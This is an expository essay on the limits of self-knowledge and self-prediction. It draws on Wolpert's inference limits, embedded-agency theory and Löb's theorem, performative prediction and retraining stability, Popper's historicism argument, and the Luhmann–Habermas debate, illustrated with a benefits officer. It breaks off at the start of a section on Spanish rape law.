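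It follows that in any set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others, since two that could would infer each other. A supervisor might be able to work out every officer's conclusions, but then no officer could be guaranteed to work out hers. Colleagues therefore cannot all know with certainty what the others will conclude. They can still check each other's work, as when Alice checks Bob's sums and he checks hers. Allowing for some error does not entirely remove this limit on mutual inference. Wolpert also has a result about the product of two devices' error probabilities, which he compares to the uncertainty principle.

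### A world larger than any model inside it

Emmy, the character Demski and Garrabrant use to explain embedded agents, would have difficulty even starting to learn in the standard Bayesian way. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a list of every way the world might be, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. Alexei can do this for his video game because he is outside it. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does it for every world a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI, so it couldn't exist in any of those worlds.

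Emmy, an observer inside the world she is trying to understand, cannot hold even one complete description of it in her mind, so the true description is not among the hypotheses she considers. Many of the usual guarantees about learning from evidence then no longer hold. Her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, she may be wrong far more often than her confidence suggests, and she may misidentify causes.

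She still has one guarantee. Suppose she starts by giving one of her rough hypotheses a probability of 1/8. Whatever she then observes, the probability she gave to that whole series of observations will be at least 1/8 of the probability the hypothesis gave it. Over a long series this penalty is small, so she predicts almost as well as her best hypothesis, but the guarantee doesn't help her if all her hypotheses are bad.

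Demski and Garrabrant's claim that an agent "can't fit inside its own head" is true of a detailed model of its current state, but not of every complete description. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, proves that any deterministic system capable of running arbitrary programs can contain a full description of itself. Some small programs, for example, print their own code. But the system can't use its description to predict everything it will do, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Demski and Garrabrant similarly allow for an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the starting state of its world but can work out their consequences only roughly. The officer might likewise know the agency's manual by heart but be unable to say what the agency will do to a particular family.

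Emmy has to think in terms of tables and chairs instead of atoms. This is rarely a problem, since people care about tables, chairs, wages and rent, and still will when physicists change their minds about atoms. But a coarse description can conflict with a finer one. Demski and Garrabrant say that such a conflict may be harmless, because everyone understands that the coarse description is approximate, or may be a sign that one of the models is seriously wrong. For example, the agency's records might list two people as one household when a visit to the flat would show that they share only a front door.

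### Löb's theorem and trusting one's own reasoning

An agent that plans ahead has to rely on its own later reasoning, and an agent that builds a successor has to rely on the successor's. Ideally it would first prove that whatever they conclude will be true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, stands in the way. Take a formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let □P mean that the system can prove P. The theorem is:

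if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Anyone who trusts a formal system will believe, for every statement P, that if the system proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this only for statements it already proves. For example, if it could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are sound.

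The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S, constructed so that it amounts to "if S has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove what S asserts, and it can also verify that S has a proof. Together these give it a proof of P. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
2. By assumption it also proves □P → P. Combining the two, it proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is just what S asserts, so the system has proved S.
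4. It can verify that it has done so, which gives □S. From □S and □S → P it proves P.

Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove and wants to hand over to a successor that reasons by the same rules. To justify this, it would have to prove that the successor's proofs are sound, which it can't do because they share the same rules. It could vouch for a successor with weaker rules, but each generation would then be weaker than the last. If the agent instead trusts its later self without any grounds, it may always leave a job for later and never do it, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox.

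Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to act on a mistaken belief that more thinking won't correct. In a puzzle that Demski and Garrabrant describe, a program chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note. It searches for proofs about the result of each choice and takes the five if it finds a proof that this pays more. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P has a proof, the program finds it and takes the five, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the program has not taken the ten, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So the program can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P then does have a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five.

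People don't make choices by searching for proofs, so this isn't evidence about benefits officers. But Demski and Garrabrant also draw a general lesson that applies to people. A false belief about an option can stop an agent from ever trying it and discovering the mistake. An officer who is sure that rejecting a recommendation achieves nothing won't reject any, so she won't find out whether she is right.

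One partial remedy for the problem of self-trust is to settle for probabilities instead of proofs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Roughly speaking, if a system using this method learns only that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now. It defers to its later self without proving that its later self is right. This holds only in the long run, with no guarantee for any particular date, and the method needs far too much computing power to be practical. It also covers only the later self's beliefs, and a later self might have different goals.

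### People as embedded agents

People are less clearly defined embedded agents than Emmy, since it is hard to say where a person's judgement begins and ends, what they value over a lifetime, or which of their conflicting wishes is really theirs.

The boundary makes it hard in practice to find out what the officer thinks. Her agency looks at what she enters in its system, but an entry may reflect a supervisor standing behind her, a colleague using her login or her hurry to catch a train. None of the agency's records shows her judgement alone. Other people can also change the judgement itself, by retraining her or tiring her out.

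Her values will probably drift as well. Most people want different things at fifteen, forty and seventy, and some judge others more harshly before lunch than after it. Suppose the officer promises herself at twenty-five that she will resign if the agency ever orders her to cut off a family with no other income. At forty-five she gets the order and finds it reasonable. In those twenty years she may have learned something about public money, or she may have become used to refusing people. She will have to decide which it was using the values she has at forty-five.

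People also want conflicting things at the same time. The officer may sincerely want both to read every file properly and to clear the pile, and what the officer does may depend on how late it is. Some people deliberately change what they want, for instance by drinking to lose their inhibitions. Others sincerely come to believe what their colleagues believe because it makes working with them easier.

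Nobody can fix this by designing a more stable officer, and it would be unwise to try, because some drift is improvement. A person who hears a good argument for the first time may drop a political opinion within half an hour. No facts have changed, but she had never worked out what followed from her own beliefs. An officer who joined the agency with a low opinion of claimants might get better at her job by changing her mind.

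An observer can still leave evidence for her later self. If she writes down the cases that shock her in her first year, and why, she can read the notes ten years later and see how much her views have changed. The notes won't show which views are right, and she may dismiss her earlier ones as naive. But she will at least know there is a difference to explain, which she might not have noticed by reflecting on her current views.

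### How much the limits matter to a check

An observer in the three-bit world may be able to answer only a few of the possible questions about it and still answer the one that matters. There are 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no questions about a world with eight states, because each state can have either answer. The observer with two bits of memory can settle a question for certain only if states that look alike to it always have the same answer. With four groups of look-alike states, that leaves 2⁴ = 16 questions, about 6% of the total. In larger worlds the share is usually far smaller. But the observer in the three-bit world can always tell whether A and B agree, which is enough if nothing else matters.

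Breuer's theorem guarantees that some states of the agency look alike to the officer, but these may not be the ones she needs to tell apart. Suppose an out-of-date database shows her the same screen for a claimant who has lost his job and one who still has his. She could distinguish them by ringing the employer. If she has no telephone, or only four minutes per file, the agency's managers are preventing her from finding out, and they could change that. The theorem also applies equally to a careless clerk and an excellent auditor, so it can't explain why the auditor catches more mistakes.

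Much of what people want to know about an organisation is hard to find out for reasons unrelated to being inside it. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) lists several general obstacles to knowledge, including chaotic systems, imprecise instruments and events with no determining cause, and an outside inspector would face these too.

The proofs also require inference without error, a much higher standard than a check needs to meet. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert says that his results prove Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense", because Laplace claimed that the future could be predicted without error. A device that answers correctly in all but one of a million histories may fail to infer anything by Wolpert's definition. Suppose that in the three-bit world C matches A 90% of the time. An observer that always assumes a match can never be sure, but it will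 be right nine times out of ten, which would be a good record for an officer detecting faults.

Some writers have claimed more than the mathematics supports. Wolpert criticises an earlier argument that a prediction about the predictor's own future can't take account of the effect of learning that prediction. He calls this "just not true" and says that adaptive control theory refutes it. Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that deals with controllers that keep revising their model of a machine while they steer it. An autopilot of this kind has to predict how the aircraft will respond to the autopilot's own corrections, and it can do so well enough to fly. The officer, too, can foresee that reading a report on fraud will make her stricter for a week, and allow for it. (It is harder when other people hear a prediction and change what they do.)

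The proofs also don't prevent other people from knowing what an insider can't know about herself. The officer can't be certain that she judges claims reliably, but a colleague can compare a hundred of her refusals with the tribunal's decisions on appeal. The colleague can't be certain of his own reliability either, which is a serious objection if the aim is to find a final checker whom nobody needs to check, but he can still find her mistakes.

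The most practical warning in this mathematics is that an observer cannot verify a copy by examining only the copy. The observer in the three-bit world could not tell from its own memory alone whether the copying had worked. Likewise, the officer cannot tell by rereading the screen whether someone entered a claimant's details correctly. She needs information that reached her by another route.

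## When describing a system changes it

A benefits officer who predicts how a report on fraud will affect her has to account only for her own reaction, but an agency that publishes a forecast has to account for the reactions of everyone who reads it. Suppose the benefits office announces every Monday how full its waiting room will be on Friday morning. If it predicts a crowd, many claimants will come on another day, and the room will have empty seats.

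A reflexive prediction changes the thing it predicts once people learn of it. Some reflexive predictions make themselves true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Opinion polls can shift votes in either direction. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) distinguishes a "bandwagon effect", when voters move towards the leading party, from an "underdog effect", when they move towards a trailing one.

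The office could try to allow for the reaction, but once it publishes the corrected forecast, people react to that too, the office has to correct it again, and so on. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani write in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress first led people to think that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. If that were right, an organisation could never correctly tell its members what they were going to do, and anyone who relied on its forecasts to check it would be misled.

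### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general reason for thinking that a society can't foresee its own future. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, which he found in Marxism. He argued as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
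3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny the first premise. Popper defended the second by pointing out that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it, so it would no longer be a future discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge. (Wolpert's propositions about inference devices are similar, but they rule out only a guarantee of never being wrong.)

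The second premise is the weakest. *Popper and the Course of History*, a Mises Wire article from a free-market institute with no sympathy for Marxism, points out that Popper makes it true by definition, since "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now. A teacher could equally tell students that they won't know some of the exam answers because nobody knows the answers they don't know, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. People can also foresee a discovery in outline, as some foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set.

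The objection defeats Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but his conclusion is still likely, since past discoveries have repeatedly surprised people. Even if unforeseen discoveries keep changing history, people can still predict some things about a society. An agency can see that its budget will run out in March without knowing what economists will believe in fifty years.

Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time so that it can notice and correct unintended effects. This relies much less on foresight than on noticing mistakes after they happen.

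### Forecasts that survive the reaction

Reflexive predictions, which can change what they predict, would be a problem even if nobody discovered anything new. Correcting a prediction for its own effect can change that effect, which calls for another correction. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that this regress can end for election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* showed the same for market prices.

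Let p be the share of seats that the office says will be full on Friday, and let f(p) be the share that is full once claimants have read the forecast. The forecast comes true if f(p) = p, and a value of p that satisfies this is called a fixed point. Since both shares must lie between 0 and 1, a fixed point must exist if f is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes attendance jump.

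Both papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that covers many quantities at once, but the reasoning for a single quantity is short. Attendance can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So as the office raises its forecast from 0 to 1, attendance starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. Since attendance can't jump as the forecast changes, the two must be equal at some point.

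Suppose f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, so that raising the forecast by ten points lowers attendance by five. The forecast is correct when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.53. The office can find this number without knowing the formula by publishing each Friday's attendance as the forecast for the next. Each error is then half the size of the previous one and in the opposite direction.

If claimants react more strongly, with f(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p (cut off at 0 and 1), there is still a fixed point at 0.48. An office that happened to publish 0.48 would be right every week. But if it starts at 0.50 and corrects itself in the same way, each error is 1.5 times as large as the last, until the office alternates between forecasting an empty room and a full one.

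Finally, suppose everybody stays away when the forecast is 0.5 or more, and everybody comes when it is lower. This reaction jumps at 0.5, so the proof doesn't apply, and no forecast can come true.

| Week | Forecast if f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p | Forecast if f(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p | Forecast with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0 |
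| 5 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0 |

So an accurate forecast may exist even though an organisation that keeps correcting its mistakes moves away from it. Whether the organisation reaches that forecast also depends on how it makes its corrections. If the office facing the stronger reaction moved its forecast only halfway towards last Friday's attendance each week, it would publish 0.50, 0.475, 0.481 and then 0.480.

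### Objections to the 1954 proofs

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to use continuous quantities, since voters come in whole numbers. In the waiting room, for example, if there are 40 seats, the milder reaction puts the fixed point at 21⅓ people. A forecast of 21 would bring 21.5 people, or 22 if we round up, and a forecast of 22 would bring 21. No whole number is exactly right, but either forecast is wrong by only one person, which would hardly matter to a claimant looking for a seat.

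Aubert also denied that mathematics alone can establish what is possible in society. This objection is stronger, because the theorem applies only if people react without jumps, and only observation can show whether they do. He added that Simon's proof was redundant because everyone already knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true, which may be so but concedes Simon's conclusion.

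In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, so the reassuring result of 1954 doesn't apply to every forecast an economist might want to publish.

Forecasters also have to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know people's full reaction to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and may never find this out. He cites Rothschild's 1964 study of farm prices, in which the price never settles if the public forecast is even slightly wrong.

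Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about public forecasts in groups with enough "hermits", his name for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. If people in such a group revise their expectations after each mistake, as they do in his model, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe the public one.

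### Retraining a program on its own effects

Computer scientists study this problem because organisations now retrain prediction programs on data the programs helped produce. Suppose the benefits agency retrains its scoring program every year on the latest files. The agency used last year's scores to decide who received support, so those scores affected what happened to the families in the files.

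Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if, on the data its own use produces, no other model would have a lower average error. Let θ be the model's settings, D(θ) the data that appear when the agency uses those settings, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss, a measure of the model's error on a case z. The settings θ* are stable if no other θ gives a lower average loss on cases drawn from D(θ*). Engineers who retrained a stable model on the data it produced would get the same model back.

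They proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or the most they can shift for each unit of change in the settings;
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards away from its lowest point, and so how firmly a given set of data pins down the best settings;
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data or the settings.

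Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. For the waiting room, the loss is the squared difference between forecast and attendance, so γ and β are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1. The milder reaction has ε = 0.5 and the stronger one has ε = 1.5, so only the milder one meets the condition. The step has no finite ε, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast around 0.5 can fill or empty the room.

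Sudden jumps like this are common where people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. A student just below it may do much better than one just above it, who doesn't get the help.

Farina and Perdomo nevertheless found a way to guarantee stability however people react. They use "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model after each observation so that its average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Many ordinary training methods have this property. If an organisation runs one of these for long enough and then picks at random among the models it has produced, the mixture is close to performatively stable. The randomness matters because a single stable model may not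 exist, or may be as hard to compute as an equilibrium in a complicated game. They extend the result to several organisations whose models affect the same people, and to people who react to the whole history of models.

They illustrate it with almost the same step as the one in the waiting room. If the office publishes the average attendance of all past Fridays, its forecasts run 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.40 and so on, approaching 0.50. In the long run, no other fixed forecast would have had a lower squared error on those Fridays, yet the room is empty one week and packed the next.

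### When the stable model is the worst one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce different data and perform better on that data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can be the worst available model. They compare this to being in an online echo chamber, where a person hears his own opinions confirmed and can't tell whether they would seem reasonable anywhere else.

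In their example, a model has one setting, θ, between −1 and 1. When an organisation uses it, the world responds with z = 0.75θ. The loss is θ²/2 − θz, and lower is better.

1. At θ = 1 the data are z = 0.75 and the loss is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.
2. On those data, θ = 0.75 would have a loss of about −0.28, so the engineers switch to it.
3. The data then move to z = 0.56, and the actual loss is about −0.14, which is worse than before.
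4. The engineers retrain again, and each round takes θ closer to 0, where the data are z = 0 and the loss is 0.

At θ = 0 they stop, because every other setting looks worse on their current data. But the true loss, once the world has responded, is −0.25θ², so every other setting would do better. The organisation started with one of the two best models and ended with the worst, even though each step improved the model on the data available at the time. Here β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the condition for retraining to settle down holds throughout.

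Miller and colleagues built this case to prove a point, and it isn't evidence of how often real programs end up this way. When a program has little influence on the people it scores, its stable version is usually close to the best one. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions would make the stable and best versions the same.

### What "accurate" means in Perdomo's theorem

Perdomo showed that accurate social prediction is always achievable, under a specific definition of accuracy. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a person, p the forecast and y what then happens. The forecaster chooses a collection of tests in advance, each a function c(x, p) that weights some cases more than others. The forecasts are accurate if, for every test, the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is within a small tolerance of zero.

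If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, forecasts have to match outcomes only on average over everybody. Simon used this standard, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. Adding a test that counts only single parents requires forecasts to match outcomes on average among single parents too. Adding more tests makes the definition rule out more kinds of error.

Perdomo proved that, for many rich collections of tests, a forecaster can efficiently learn to pass every test, even if the reaction to its forecasts contains any number of jumps. The forecaster may have to choose between forecasts at random. The theorem also assumes that a forecast can change what happens to people but not the facts about them that it was based on. That excludes, for instance, claimants who change their answers on the form because they know how the program works.

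Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still have very little value, as Perdomo shows with an example in which forecasts nearly fulfil themselves. In housing terms, suppose the agency predicts each family's chance of keeping its home for a year, and landlords and caseworkers act on the prediction. Suppose the true chance is then one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower when it is above 50%. Every forecast is off by one point. But if the agency picks at random between 50% and slightly above 50%, the errors cancel out, and the forecasts pass every test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike.

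About half the families then keep their homes, as the agency predicted, but the forecasts don't show which half. The forecasts' average squared error is 0.25, nearly the worst possible. If the agency had predicted 100% for everyone, 99% would have kept their homes and the error would have been 0.01.

Predicting 0% for everyone would also have had an error of 0.01, and nearly every family would have been evicted. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either forecast. Perdomo notes that designers can instead judge a model by the outcomes it brings about, but they must first decide which outcomes they want.

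### Accuracy is not correction

An officer who checked the housing forecasts against the files would find that they were right on average and that retraining changed nothing. She might reasonably report that the program was working. To discover that it was causing half the families to lose their homes, she would need to know what would have happened under different forecasts, which her files didn't record. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that engineers can confirm that a model is stable by looking only at the data it produces, but to confirm that it is the best one, they have to compare it with every other model on the data that each would produce. The agency could start by trying different forecasts in one district.

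A forecast can even be accurate because it caused the harm it predicted. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If depositors all believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, though it might have survived without the forecast.

A good warning, on the other hand, often turns out false because people act on it. Schools predict which students will drop out so that they can help them, and every student who stays because of that help makes the prediction look worse. Suppose the officer warns that 200 families will be evicted by the winter because of out-of-date records. If her managers repair the database and only 20 families are evicted, the check worked even though her forecast was wrong by 180. Her forecast would have been exactly right if they had ignored her and 200 families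 had been evicted.

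## Luhmann's claim that every observer has a blind spot

Before the officer could predict 200 evictions, she had to decide what to count. Suppose she counts a family as evicted if bailiffs removed it and as housed otherwise. A family that left a week earlier to sleep on a relative's floor then counts as housed, because she has no category for it. She could add a third category, but that would leave somebody out too, such as the tenant who keeps his flat by skipping meals.

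Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist, thought that every observer is in the officer's position. He concluded that people who criticise their society always miss something too, and that nobody can direct a society as a whole. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued with him about this for almost thirty years.

### Drawing a distinction

Luhmann's starting point was *Laws of Form* (1969), in which the British mathematician George Spencer Brown opens a calculus with the instruction "Draw a distinction!" A distinction has two sides, and people draw one to indicate one side and not the other. In *System as Difference*, the text of a 1991 lecture, Luhmann (2006) gives the example of the distinction between men and women, which is no use for indicating a microphone. Referring to people who are both requires a new term, which again has to differ from something else.

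Luhmann defines observing as drawing a distinction and indicating one side of it. By this definition, a court observes when it rules that a contract is illegal, and a person observes when they notice a bird. Luhmann told his audience that he had never tested Spencer Brown's calculus technically, but he needed only its first step, which is to draw a distinction.

The blind spot follows from the definition:

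1. To observe, the officer has to use some distinction, such as evicted or housed.
2. While she uses it she can indicate either side, but she isn't looking at the distinction itself.
3. To examine it she needs another distinction, such as useful and useless categories.
4. She then takes that one for granted in the same way.

A blind spot is what an observer cannot see while observing, because the distinction in use presupposes it. The term comes from the eye, which has no receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The physicist Heinz von Foerster liked to show people this gap, which they don't otherwise notice. Breuer's theorem applies only to observers inside the system they observe, but Luhmann's claim would apply to outsiders too.

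Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He wanted the field to study its own researchers too, and called this second-order cybernetics, or the cybernetics of observing systems. Iguchi (2025) explains in *The Importance of First-Order Observation in Luhmann's Systems Theory* that Luhmann took the idea of second-order observation from von Foerster. It means observing how an observer observes, including which distinctions the observer uses and what those distinctions leave out.

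A colleague who reads the officer's table can see that it leaves out families staying on a relative's floor. But he is using a distinction of his own, perhaps between complete and incomplete lists of families, and may not notice that the table also leaves out people who live alone. According to *Niklas Luhmann, Observing Systems and Social Critique* (Salem, 2014), a person can be both a first-order and a second-order observer, but never at the same time.

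Luhmann didn't think second-order observation was always better. Iguchi points out that from the 1990s Luhmann often warned against relying on it alone. In disputes about risk, for example, the people who take a decision and the people it affects can become so busy interpreting each other that the conflict gets worse. He advised them to go back to talking about the risk. In the benefits office, managers might say that officers notice only hard cases, and officers might say that managers notice only budgets, without anyone reading the case file.

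### Why Luhmann puts people outside society

The most disputed part of Luhmann's theory is that society doesn't consist of people. He looked for a single kind of event that leads to more events of the same kind, as life leads to more life. He rejected action because someone brushing her teeth alone is acting without doing anything social. He chose communication, which happens when one person passes on information and another understands it well enough for the exchange to continue. In his theory, society consists of all such communication. Minds and bodies belong to its environment, which is everything outside society, including things society needs to exist.

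The officer may think about a file for an hour, but only what she says or writes becomes part of the agency's business. Her supervisor responds to her words and has to guess at the rest. Neither she nor the agency can simply install opinions in the other. Luhmann remarked that it would be terrible if someone could enter another person's consciousness and inject thoughts into it. Salem adds that minds can still disturb, stimulate and irritate communication, which is all the influence the theory allows them.

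Luhmann also thought that modern society has divided into specialised systems such as law, the economy, science and the mass media. Each is "operationally closed", which means that its operations arise only from its own earlier operations. A judgment rests on statutes and earlier judgments, and a payment gives someone the money for another payment. According to the Political Theology Network's introduction to Luhmann, a closed system can still take in information about its environment, precisely because its own operations filter out most of it. Judges learn about medicine, bridges and marriages, but only through questions that matter to a legal decision.

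Each system has a code, a distinction with two values that marks what belongs to the system. In law the values are legal and illegal, in the economy payment and non-payment, in science true and untrue. The code of the mass media is information and non-information, and it is unusual because publishing a piece of news turns it from information into non-information.

### An engineer's objection

Suppose an engineer at a chemical works on the Rhine thinks her company is wrong to discharge a solvent that harms fish. Its permit doesn't mention the solvent. She tells her manager, who says he sympathises, but nothing happens. She then tries a lawyer, the finance department and a newspaper.

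The lawyer asks whether the discharge breaks any law. He finds a general duty to protect rivers and thinks he can argue that the company has breached it. If the case reaches court, the judge will have to decide whether the discharge is legal, and won't be able to base that decision on the engineer's belief that it is wrong.

The finance department compares the €2 million cost of a filter with the €500,000 in likely fines, and the company doesn't buy one. Then a supermarket chain threatens to cancel a contract that brings in €3 million in profit, and the company buys the filter, even though the solvent is no more harmful than before.

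The newspaper's editor wants to know what is new. An engineer who accuses her own employer is news on Tuesday, but by Thursday readers already know about it. To keep the subject in the paper, the editor needs something new, such as a resignation or a photograph of dead fish.

Luhmann himself used dead fish in the Rhine as an example. He said a sociologist studies how people communicate about the fish, including who takes up the subject and what follows, and he left the deaths themselves to others. In his theory, a topic changes code when it passes from one system to another. In this case, the engineer's moral objection prompted all three responses but wasn't a reason in any of them. That isn't always bad, since few people would want judges to punish whatever an engineer considers wrong.

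### The argument that nobody can steer society

From this account of observation and society, Luhmann reaches his conclusion about critics in a few steps:

1. Society consists of communications, and criticism of society is a communication. Critics therefore take part in what they criticise, even if they write as though from outside.
2. People in each specialised system can deal only with what fits its code. No code covers all the others, so no part of society represents the whole.
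3. A system's operations come only from its own earlier operations. Outsiders can disturb the system but can't determine what happens in it next.
4. Therefore no critic or institution can steer society from a privileged position.

The first premise is true by Luhmann's definition of society, but people who take part in something can still be right about it. Parliament seems to contradict the second premise, since it can legislate on almost anything. Luhmann would answer that politics is one more specialised system. A majority can vote to subsidise a coal mine, but it can't make the mine profitable or a theory about coal true by voting.

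The third premise is the doubtful one, because "determine" is a strong word. When Parliament taxes coal, it doesn't determine what each company does, but it can be fairly sure that companies will burn less if the tax is high enough. *Social Systems* (1984), the first full statement of Luhmann's theory, also allows that people within a system can notice some of the harm it does, as when doctors recognise illnesses that doctors have caused. But Luhmann thought society lacked any system for keeping track of the problems that its specialised systems cause one another.

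The conclusion is therefore narrower than it first appears, because an officer who wants the agency to repair its database doesn't need to steer society. Salem is more pessimistic and thinks people will eventually absorb or forget even the most radical criticism. He cites the literary theorist Peter Bürger, who observed that audiences came to expect the Dadaists' shocks and so weren't much changed by them. Criticism often ends that way, but the four steps don't show that it has to.

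### Habermas's reply

In 1971 Habermas and Luhmann published a joint book whose title is a question about whether Luhmann was offering a theory of society or a social technology. According to Kjaer, in *Systems in Context*, its central question was whether people could still hope to free themselves through rational political steering. Habermas thought they could, but Luhmann disagreed. According to *No Consensus*, an interview with Maren Lehmann and Ingrid Volkmer, Habermas had found Luhmann's view of society too conservative. Luhmann replied that criticism first needs an adequate description of society, and that Habermas was repeating old utopias instead of providing one.

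Habermas gave his fullest answer in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). He conceded that the state is only one specialised system among several and that a government can't remake society by decree. His evidence for the second point was the welfare state, which was meant to give people freer lives but also surrounded them with rules and officials.

But Habermas denied that society consists only of specialised systems. People also share what he called a lifeworld, the language and background assumptions they rely on when they deal with one another. In a single conversation in ordinary language, neighbours can discuss the river as a place to fish, a source of jobs and a matter for the courts. Newspapers, associations, political parties and public meetings carry such conversations further. Habermas called these settings public spheres and thought their boundaries were porous, so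 a rough picture of society as a whole could form in them. He accepted that this picture would be diffuse and fallible, and that public opinion can't act by itself. But he thought public opinion could still set limits to the economy and the state, and make the people who run them more sensitive to the effects of what they do.

Habermas also thought that Luhmann's idea of language was too thin. In Luhmann's theory, when two people agree, each person's consent is a separate state, and no shared reasons can guarantee that the two coincide. Habermas replied that people who talk to each other have to assume that they can mean the same thing by the same words, and that either can ask the other for reasons. Leydesdorff, in *Response to Nadia Stoyanova Kennedy & David Kennedy*, thinks language can reconcile the two theories, because specialised media such as truth and power develop out of it.

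His other objection applies Luhmann's theory to itself. Luhmann treats knowledge as one of the ways systems cope with a complicated environment and keep going. If that applies to sociology, his own theory is one of those ways, and it is hard to see why anyone should think it true rather than just useful to sociologists. If Luhmann offers reasons that anyone can weigh, he is relying on the kind of shared argument that his theory explains away.

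### Luhmann's answer

Luhmann applied the theory to himself. He said in his lecture that sociologists can take the attitude of external observers, "who we can never be in reality", and that every theory of society is part of the society it describes. He therefore claimed no privileged standpoint and saw no need to justify one. Luhmann aimed a speech at the Frankfurt School, the tradition Habermas belongs to. A university reading group's discussion of that speech summarises his reply about consensus, which is that even if people agree on an observation, someone else can always observe how they made it and challenge it (TSElosophers, 2023). Luhmann could also have pointed out that most citizens know about distant events only from the media, where editors have already selected what is new.

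Luhmann is consistent in applying the theory to himself, but he still needs evidence and argument to give anyone a reason to believe it. His limited standpoint doesn't make him wrong. But if people with different blind spots can check his theory against the evidence and find mistakes in it, they can do the same with a government's account of its welfare system. Habermas needs little more than that to defend criticism, though he still has to show that public criticism reaches the specialised systems in a form that has some effect there.

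In later years Habermas and Luhmann argued about this mainly in connection with law. Harste (2020), in *Law and Morality*, describes 1988 lectures in which Habermas said that legal procedures can produce legitimate results only if they are open to moral argument. Luhmann thought that moral arguments might enter a legal decision but that nothing guarantees they will. Kjaer thinks the two positions came so close that Habermas's theory of law can be read as a moral superstructure on Luhmann's description of society. *The Autopoietic Turn in Habermas' Legal Philosophy* (2014) argues that Habermas had by then abandoned his earlier account of social systems altogether.

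### How protest changed Spanish rape law

Harste uses the example of rape to show how much legal argument can differ from moral judgement. Almost everyone condemns rape, but a court will acquit a man who probably committed it if the evidence leaves room for doubt. Protests in Spain provide a test of both theories, because the protesters objected to the law's definition of the crime.

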